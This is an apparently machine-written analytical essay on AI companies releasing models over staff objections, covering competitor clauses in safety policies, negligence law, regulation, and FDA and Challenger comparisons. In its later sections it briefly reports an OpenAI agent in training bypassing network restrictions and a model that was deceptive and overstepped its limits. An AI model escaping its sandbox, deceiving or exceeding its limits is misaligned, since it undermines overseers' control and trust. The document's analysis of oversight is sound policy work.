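Companies with close competitors have held back for two weeks to four months and stayed among the leaders. The company that waited four months was well ahead at the time. None of them held back when clearly behind, and in December 2025 OpenAI responded to Google's lead by declaring a code red. It is too early to judge the delays of autumn 2026, because a training run that starts in January won't produce anything to sell for some time.

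These delays were long compared with what staff have usually asked for. OpenAI's August 2026 pause alone lasted longer than the nine days its safety teams reportedly had to test GPT-4o.

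## How do company safety rules and the law treat these reasons?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own delays, and both have written rules about how competition affects their precautions. A competitor clause lets a company relax its own safety rule in response to rivals' actions, which makes part of the competitive-pressure argument official policy. Courts are less receptive to that argument. US judges can cite a 1932 ruling that a business can be negligent even when it is as careful as everyone else in its industry.

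### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three dangerous abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

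The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
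- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement said "we may adjust our requirements" and listed the conditions in the next sentence. Fortune reported that critics objected to the line, but the conditions make the clause much narrower than the argument executives usually make. A rival that launches first or has a better model doesn't trigger it. If the clause had existed in May 2024, OpenAI could not have used it to justify launching GPT-4o the day before Google's conference.

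The conditions protect people least when a rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon and a rival's block 10 percent. OpenAI could cut its rate to 20 percent and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the cut adds little to the overall risk, because an attacker can already go to the rival. That argument would fail if OpenAI's model were more capable or reached many more people, but OpenAI itself assesses how much risk the change adds.

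Rivals can also influence a release even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the four conditions don't apply at that step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it could count a rival's carelessness in favour of a release without announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

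### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, required only that a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

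In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went further by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but mostly just recommends the stronger measures it thinks more dangerous models need. Anthropic previously started from demanding safeguards that it could lower because of a rival, but it now starts from less demanding ones and promises more in certain situations.

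| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
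| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the others. It describes the situation in which an executive is most likely to cite competitive pressure. "Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. In version 3.0, it meant a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

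Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. The competitive-pressure argument depends on this claim, which Google and OpenAI executives had rarely made about a contested launch. But Kaplan was defending a general policy, not answering a warning about a particular model.

In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds had been less useful than it hoped for persuading governments and other companies to act. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the strongest protections in place alone. A RAND report had found that security good enough to stop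 the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

That last reason doesn't depend on competition. If nobody can protect a model against such hackers, a company that promised to do so has to pause or break its promise, even if it has no rivals. Competition is relevant only when the company explains why it won't pause.

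### The critics' reply

Many people had believed the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic could answer that its policy had always contained an exception for competitors, but Williams and Freund point out that the company let people believe the commitment was binding.

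Their own first reaction was rather negative. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They believed a pause would have been a credible warning that could push governments to act, and that governments wouldn't react the same way to a report in which a company admitted a high risk and then justified going ahead. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

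They came to see the new policy more favourably after studying it closely, particularly because Anthropic would publish more about its safety goals and the risks of its models. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so losing the promise worried them less than it worried others. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that each new model added little risk. They thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits. That is a good argument for dropping a promise the company doesn't intend to honour, but it is less persuasive in showing that Anthropic couldn't have honoured it, since the company has delayed models both before and after the change.

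Anthropic did add some checks. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must publish what it knows about competitors' precautions, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

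Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the three promises about competitors and adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. The delay to its next training run, announced in November, is consistent with this. The trust can now ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic no longer promises to show the full risk report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see it, while the others get a version with some passages removed. That may protect secrets, but it means fewer employees can base an objection on all the evidence.

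### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind used similar wording in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did the same. Unlike OpenAI, it did not require itself to stay more protective than the careless rival.

In the framework it published that month, Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, given what people could already do with other tools. This test can have much the same effect as a competitor clause. Once a rival has released a model with a dangerous ability, a Meta model with the same ability no longer meets the "uniquely" condition, so Meta can release it without relaxing any rule.

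### Does writing the reason down constrain it?

A written clause gives employees something to check, unlike an executive's bare statement that "rivals won't wait." At OpenAI, they can ask which rival the company means, how it confirmed what the rival did and whether it has told the public. They can also request a summary of a model's test results and report a suspected violation.

The clause also allows weaker safeguards. An employee who objected to weaker protections under Anthropic's 2023 policy could say that the company was breaking a public promise. Under version 3.0, they might have to argue that the company's judgement was poor, which is harder to prove. OpenAI's clause constrains executives more, because they need a specific event before they can relax anything. Anthropic's policy leaves more to executives' judgement but requires a fuller explanation when they rely on comparisons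 with rivals.

Most of the staff objections at Google and OpenAI would fall outside these clauses. Neither company's definition of catastrophe covers bad diving advice or a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. When employees warn about such harms, executives can cite competition without meeting any of the conditions.

### Why industry custom is not a full defence

The law of negligence covers these smaller harms. In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied receivers, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide in the end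 what care requires.

An AI company can't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that its competitors also test for a week. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and it often persuades juries. But those competitors may be hurrying because they are under pressure from the company itself.

Competition can still matter as part of the cost of being careful. Under a formula Hand later gave, a person is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. In the earlier example with invented numbers, four weeks of successful testing cost 10 units and prevented about 26 units of expected harm, so by this formula the company should have waited. If the delay had cost 50 units, the company would have had a much better defence. A court might not accept all 50 units, though, especially if most of them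 were profit the company hoped to win from a rival.

Product liability depends more on the product than on how carefully the company behaved. Under a test that many US states use, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A company can point to the state of the art and argue that nobody knew how to make a safer version at the time. In 2023, Google could have argued this about a chatbot that never makes false statements, but it would have been harder to argue about one that refuses to give diving advice.

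Competitors' products can be evidence of whether a product's design was defective. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver who had crashed a pickup truck argued that it should have come with electronic stability control as standard. The California Supreme Court held that the jury could hear that competing trucks didn't have it as standard either, because this could help jurors judge the trade-offs in the design. But it did not make industry custom a complete defence. If a rival had released its chatbot in stages or tested it for longer, a plaintiff could also use that to show that more care was feasible.

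These principles may matter in the Raine lawsuit in a California court, though lawyers have disputed whether a chatbot is a product. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the lack of care caused the injury, which is difficult when the harm builds up over months of conversation.

Staff objections can weaken a company's legal position. A written warning is evidence that the company knew about a danger, and a reply that mentions only the release date suggests the company did not weigh that danger properly. Iterative deployment is also a weak defence here, because a company can't easily claim it released a product to discover a fault its employees had already described.

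Liability is less useful against catastrophes because it makes a company pay after people are hurt, and no company could pay for the deaths of millions. An executive who expects any such disaster to bankrupt the company has little financial reason to care how much larger it gets. Lawmakers have therefore begun to regulate these risks in advance.

### What the new rules require before release

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists other duties, including reporting safety incidents within 15 days and protecting whistle-blowers. The law doesn't set a minimum testing period, require an outside audit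 or let officials stop a launch. A company can comply and still release a model over its employees' objections, as long as it follows its framework and doesn't mislead the public about it.

The law holds developers to what they publish, so it matters which document a promise is in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A competitor clause in a voluntary policy can relax the company's voluntary promises but not its statutory duties.

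The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding, although it is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They normally report to the EU's AI Office before release and bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. The companies still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify those criteria to a regulator.

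Illinois (SB 315) and New York have also passed laws on frontier AI. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Democrats in Congress have mostly resisted attempts to weaken the states' safeguards, while technology groups complain about the burden of complying with different rules. A federal law could override the states on several subjects, including third-party audits.

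### Do the companies support rules for their rivals?

An executive who says "we would wait if our rivals did" has a good reason to support a law that makes everyone wait, because it would remove the disadvantage of being careful alone. Whether the executive supports such a law is a useful test of consistency. An executive can consistently oppose a particular bill, since it may be badly written or leave out the rivals that matter most, but should then be able to say what kind of binding rule would be acceptable.

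OpenAI did badly on this test at first. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for the most expensive models. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was based. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to protect developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, which would have left its competitors with fewer binding rules.

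By September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. An executive worried about competition should want such rules. The position is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 complaint that the rules should be national, but not with its 2025 proposal for voluntary cooperation.

Google's record is harder to reconcile with its executives' statements. According to Semafor, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Yet Google had opposed SB 1047 and, in 2025, asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier AI. It did sign the EU code, but warned that Europe's rules could slow AI development there. Hassabis runs only one part of Google, so he may sincerely want rules that the company's lobbyists oppose.

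### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has backed more regulation than OpenAI or Google, but not consistently. It asked for changes to SB 1047 in 2024, including weaker powers to punish companies before any harm had occurred, and later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, and called for a national transparency standard. He argued that companies might stop voluntarily publishing safety information as their models became more powerful. Anthropic supported SB 53 that September.

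Williams and Freund still thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing too little. They argued that if competition prevents one developer from being careful enough, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for rules that bind all developers. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

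The draft bill Anthropic circulated that autumn was weaker than this might suggest. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and serious enough to cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have to report such a danger within 72 hours, but developers could pay them directly.

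Under these limits, officials could not have stopped Bard over its diving advice or GPT-4o over the risk that people might become dependent on it. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

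thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than worried about a lack of enforcement against everyone. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, was more sympathetic. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had proposed, but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. He thought that limits on emergency shutdowns could make sense if a president might abuse the power against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, since the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

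Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill as a starting point for discussion. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that put no limits on state or federal regulation. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

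### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Amodei went considerably further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November 2026. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises his five principles for a law:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block unsafe models.
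- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones.
- Developers could not keep advancing past certain levels of capability unless their safeguards improved too.

States could pass stricter laws, which parts of the October draft would have prevented. Companies that obeyed the new rules could still be sued for harm they caused. This fits the principle in *The T.J. Hooper* that meeting the industry's standard doesn't prove a company was careful enough.

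Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of its own, but for only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The gap may show how much competition matters to him, since a law would make competitors wait too. A critic could reasonably ask why Anthropic can't wait longer now, especially as it has already delayed a training run by six weeks.

Some politicians think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But Stanton, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules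 as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), expects Congress to be more favourable when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

No American law can make a Chinese developer wait, and President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei proposes stopping exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and protecting American models from theft and copying. He argues that this would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful. If Chinese companies caught up anyway, American executives could still cite competition as a reason to release a model, even after Congress had bound all their domestic rivals. But they would then have to show that a Chinese model was about to do the same harm.

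## How can a sound reason be told from an all-purpose override?

Competitive pressure and iterative deployment can each be a sound reason to release a system over a staff objection. But rivals are always building something, and a company nearly always learns something from real users, so an executive could cite either reason at any launch. A reason becomes an all-purpose override when it would justify release no matter what the objection was.

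A quick way to spot an all-purpose override is to imagine a much worse objection and see whether the reply still fits. When two OpenAI employees emailed executives in 2026 about poor monitoring, the executives replied, in Frenkel and colleagues' paraphrase, that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. They could have given the same reply to a complaint about the model's name or a report that it had designed a biological weapon. A reply such as "The fault you found appears only in a version we aren't releasing" would fit only one objection, and the employees could check whether it was true.

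Six questions turn this into a fuller test:

1. Did the executive answer the specific objection?
2. Did anyone say beforehand what finding would stop the release?
3. Did the company consider a cheaper option, such as a short delay or a staged release?
4. Did anyone check the claim about rivals?
5. Did someone without a stake in the date make the decision?
6. Did later lessons ever slow a release?

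### Why these questions

An employee who warns of a harm needs a reply about that harm. An executive might say that it is unlikely, that engineers have fixed it, or that people would suffer it anyway from a rival's product. They can also concede the harm and argue that the benefits are greater, as long as they say how much harm they are accepting. An executive who says only "We will fall behind" has explained what the company would lose by waiting, but not how much harm the release might do.

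Naming the stopping point in advance helps because people who have already announced a date tend to find reasons why a bad result doesn't count. It also saves time. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. Staff may have needed some of that time to confirm the alert, but a rule agreed beforehand leaves less to discuss.

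The question about more limited options matters because both reasons usually support some kind of release but seldom a full release on a particular day. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI gave the model to some cybersecurity customers first, with other paying customers to follow and no access for free users. An executive who has thought about a plan like this can explain why it would or wouldn't work for the next model.

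Claims about what a rival is about to release, and how safe it is, are claims of fact. AI companies already study each other's products closely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. A company that can make that comparison can also spend an afternoon asking a rival's chatbot for diving advice. It can't test a model the rival hasn't released, so an executive making claims about one should admit to guessing.

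People with a stake in a release date will find it harder to take bad news seriously. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year. Fully independent review is difficult because the people who understand a model best tend to work for the company that built it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly solves this with advisory committees of outside experts, who advise while the agency decides. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, reports that the agency usually followed its committees' advice and that, when it didn't, it was usually more cautious than they were. By contrast, Google's reviewers were more cautious than the company when it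 launched Bard.

The question about later lessons applies mainly to iterative deployment. A company that releases systems to learn from them should sometimes learn that the next one has to wait. If it has released ten systems and never delayed, scaled back or withdrawn one because of what it learned from an earlier one, it has been either very lucky or inattentive. Nobody can answer this question on launch day, but it gets easier as the company's record grows.

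### Where the two reasons part

Executives can easily give both reasons at once, because both favour releasing. They recommend different things about almost everything else.

Suppose a company plans to give a chatbot to 1 percent of its users in the first week, 10 percent in the second and everyone in the third. During the first week, a rival announces a similar product. If the company is releasing to learn, this news gives it no reason to hurry. It can still learn just as much from its own users, and it can now also watch what goes wrong for the rival's. A company releasing to compete, however, should open the chatbot to everyone immediately.

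Now suppose no rival appears, but a few users in the first week report something strange. A company that wants to learn would stop at 1 percent until it understood the reports, while one that wants to compete would carry on unless the fault was likely to drive customers away. A company's actions in such weeks are better evidence of its reasons than anything it writes in a launch post.

Together, the two reasons can justify release in any situation. When rivals are far behind, an executive can say that the company should use its lead to learn from real users. When a rival is close, the executive can say that there is no time to wait. Each statement may be sincere when it is made, but an executive who is free to switch between them will always have a reason not to delay.

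Some of the conflict is avoidable, because a company can announce a product to compete for attention and release it later to learn from users. If OpenAI did choose 13 May 2024 to upstage Google, it could have demonstrated GPT-4o that day and released the text version two weeks later. It did something like this with the voice features. But an announcement creates a new deadline, since customers start asking where the product is.

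### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Too few AI launches have happened, and too few public records of them exist, to measure whether hurried ones do more harm. Drug regulation offers more data. Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that patients waited too long. Since then it has worked to deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months.

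Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on an American drug label. In the first version of the study, the figures were 14 percent for drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent for the rest. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, but said "a whole bunch" were also missing from the agency's own records. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the other 226.

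Those percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. Three fewer problems in the first group and three more in the second would cut the ratio from about three to less than two. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how a handful of warning labels are judged.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suspected that hurried reviewers cut short the final stage, when they settle a drug's label and risk-management plan. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out other obvious influences. After correcting for both, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically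 significant". Nardinelli wasn't a neutral party, since he had also answered the 2008 study as an economist at the FDA, but that is no reason to dismiss the corrections.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoided the disputed deadlines in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, 18.6 percent of the year's total, though no rule requires it. Regulators seem to want to finish pending work before the new year, and American regulators also hurry before Thanksgiving. Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reports of side effects, including deaths, than others for the same kinds of disease. The effect was stronger in Decembers that followed a slow year. The researchers found no sign that December's drugs were harder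 to review or that companies timed their applications to get an easy review.

Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and it relies on reports of side effects, which are more common for popular drugs. It also doesn't measure how much patients gained from the extra approvals, so it can't show whether the rush did more harm than good. If regulators are normally too cautious, hurrying might even help. Still, the December evidence makes it more likely that Carpenter was right about the general pattern, even if the size of his effect is uncertain.

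Hurried reviewers err toward saying yes because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, everyone can see a missed deadline at once and punish it, while the costs of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. Likewise, customers and investors notice a late AI product immediately, but more than a year passed before anyone publicly connected GPT-4o with mental health crises.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. FDA reviewers had months and evidence from human trials, while OpenAI's testers had about a week for the last tests of GPT-4o. The FDA also judges other people's products, whereas an AI company judges its own, so the pressure to approve is probably greater at the company. But a company can change its chatbot for every user within a day, and nobody can change pills that patients have already taken. Cohen and colleagues' proposal for a "holding tank", in which regulators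 would review a second time some drugs that they had approved during a rush, applies best to AI. An AI company could do the same by keeping a hurried release small until a second team had looked at the results.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected that cold weather might affect the seals, but NASA managers went ahead with the launch. A presidential commission portrayed the managers as knowingly taking a chance and breaking rules to keep to the schedule.

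The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she began with the same view, because she was looking for an example of misconduct. Thirteen months into her research, she discovered that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. She then reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions from interviews and the agency's documents, and concluded that the disaster was a mistake.

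O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, its success became a reason to accept the same damage again, and then slightly more. Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people come to see something that once worried them as normal. Managers and engineers did this together, and the engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared the earlier risk assessments.

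In 1985, after serious damage to the seals, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a formal status for problems grave enough to justify not launching. The manager of the booster project then formally waived it before every remaining flight. Saying in advance what would stop a launch isn't enough if the person running the project can waive the rule each time.

At NASA, staff doubts also dropped out before a problem reached the top level. Reviews began with thick packages of charts and all-day arguments, which staff eventually cut to two pages and ten minutes. An impartial person at the top would have been little help, because they would have read the same two pages. Google's leaders may have been in a similar position with Bard, if Jen Gennai did remove the reviewers' recommendation before passing on their evaluation.

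AI companies could slide in the same way. If a model launches after a week of testing and no disaster is visible, a week looks like enough. OpenAI came close to this reasoning when it cited safe use by hundreds of millions of people as a reason for confidence in its assessment of GPT-4o. But the published testing periods have lengthened as well as shortened, so they don't show a steady slide.

The shuttle differs from a chatbot in several ways. Engineers could inspect the seals after each flight, while OpenAI had no comparable measure of how dependent its users were becoming. NASA could not roll back a launch. It competed for money and prestige, but no rival was about to fly the same astronauts on a worse rocket, so its managers couldn't argue that waiting would save nobody. Vaughan also studied NASA because it had suffered a disaster. Other organisations may accept small departures for years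 without harm, and a study like hers would not find them.

### Five decisions compared

The table applies the questions to the main cases. "Unknown" means that the public record is silent.

| Question | Bard, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Emails about monitoring, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the specific objection? | Partly, with extra guardrails | Disputed | Partly, by citing what users liked | No, as reported | Yes, by accepting it |
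| Said beforehand what would stop it? | Partly, in its readiness scores | Yes, a "high" risk score | Not for flattery | Unknown | Partly, in its alignment standards |
| Considered a cheaper option? | Yes, a limited launch | Partly, an earlier version as a fallback | Yes, a small trial first | Unknown | Unknown |
| Checked the claim about rivals? | No such claim on record | No such claim on record | No such claim on record | No such claim on record | No such claim on record |
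| Decision by someone without a stake? | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did later lessons slow a release? | Unknown | Apparently not o1, four months later | Possibly GPT-6.1 Astra | Training paused after the Hugging Face attack | Too early to tell |

The row about rivals has the same entry in every column because no executive is on record telling the objectors that a competitor would do the same harm anyway. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the executives were right about their rivals.

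The GPT-4o case shows that a clear stopping rule is not enough, because staff wanted more time to find out whether the model violated it. The first cell is marked "disputed" because OpenAI's defence of its tests addresses that complaint, but Mira Murati's reported reply that the date could not change does not.

OpenAI's reason for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra matches what its researchers had found. Besides overstepping its limits, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The record doesn't show whether those faults would have stopped the release if OpenAI's agents hadn't already been in the news.

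Adding up the answers as a score would be a mistake. Google did well on the question of less drastic options by limiting Bard's launch, but a limited launch doesn't protect a diver who is among the first users. Leaving the objection unanswered is the most serious failure, because the other answers can then show only that the company was careful about something else. Most of the unknowns concern who decided and what they considered. A company could fill them in with a one-page record of each serious objection, the reply and the name of the person who decided.

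### The case for the executives

Some objections are wrong, and a big company will hear objections to almost any launch. Suppose 1,000 employees test a good chatbot, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of urging managers not to launch it. The chance that at least one will object is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Google thanked 80,000 employees for testing Bard, a far larger group. An executive can't stop every launch that somebody opposes, but should pay more attention when several people find the same fault independently.

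Many objections are also about quality. The employee who called Bard "cringe-worthy" was probably right, but the embarrassment falls on the company, and its executives are entitled to risk that.

Caution has drawbacks that the objector may not see. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it was hard to keep a model within its limits and still let it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A model that gave up at the first obstacle would never exceed its instructions, but customers would have little use for it.

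Warnings also look clearer after a disaster than they did at the time. The Challenger commission reported that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. Vaughan found the memo. Ray had written that making *no change* to the design was unacceptable, and had listed ways to fix it. Ray later joined the team that carried out those changes. Most of what the public knows about objections at AI companies comes from reporters writing after something had gone wrong, often from sources who felt ignored. Some of those warnings may have been milder in the original, and some executives may have given fuller replies than those that leaked. That is a good reason to read the "no" under the 2026 emails cautiously.

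### Objections that would block anything

Staff can give all-purpose reasons too. "We haven't tested it enough" is true of every released system, because no amount of testing can prove that a chatbot will never do harm. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster contractor, warned in a memo of "catastrophe" if NASA didn't fix the seals. At NASA the word was an official category that covered more than 700 of the shuttle's parts, though the commission read it as an alarm. The shuttle would never have flown if that word alone had been enough to stop a launch.

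The same six questions apply to an employee who objects. The employee should name a harm that this system could do, and respond if the company offers a reason to think it unlikely. They should be able to say what result would satisfy them. They should have considered whether a smaller release would address the problem, and what people will use in the meantime if the company waits. Their own stake also matters. A safety team gains influence when managers have to wait for it, although an employee who owns shares in the company may lose money by speaking up. The last question is whether the employee has ever withdrawn an objection after seeing the results. Someone who has opposed every launch for five years may be right about the next one, but executives will learn little from the objection.

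By these standards, the people who tested Bard's diving advice made a very good objection. They named the harm and gave examples, and Google could have answered them by making Bard refuse such questions. The emails about monitoring were also good objections, because the remedy was narrow and didn't require OpenAI to abandon the models. "Please do not launch" was a weak objection on its own, though the employee who wrote it may have had better reasons than the message contained. The GPT-4o complaints fall somewhere in between. A request for more time is specific if it comes with a list of unfinished tests, but without one the delay can continue indefinitely.

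A specific objection may still have no effect. Independent researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first ignored their reports. OpenAI says it acted immediately on the flaws researchers raised.

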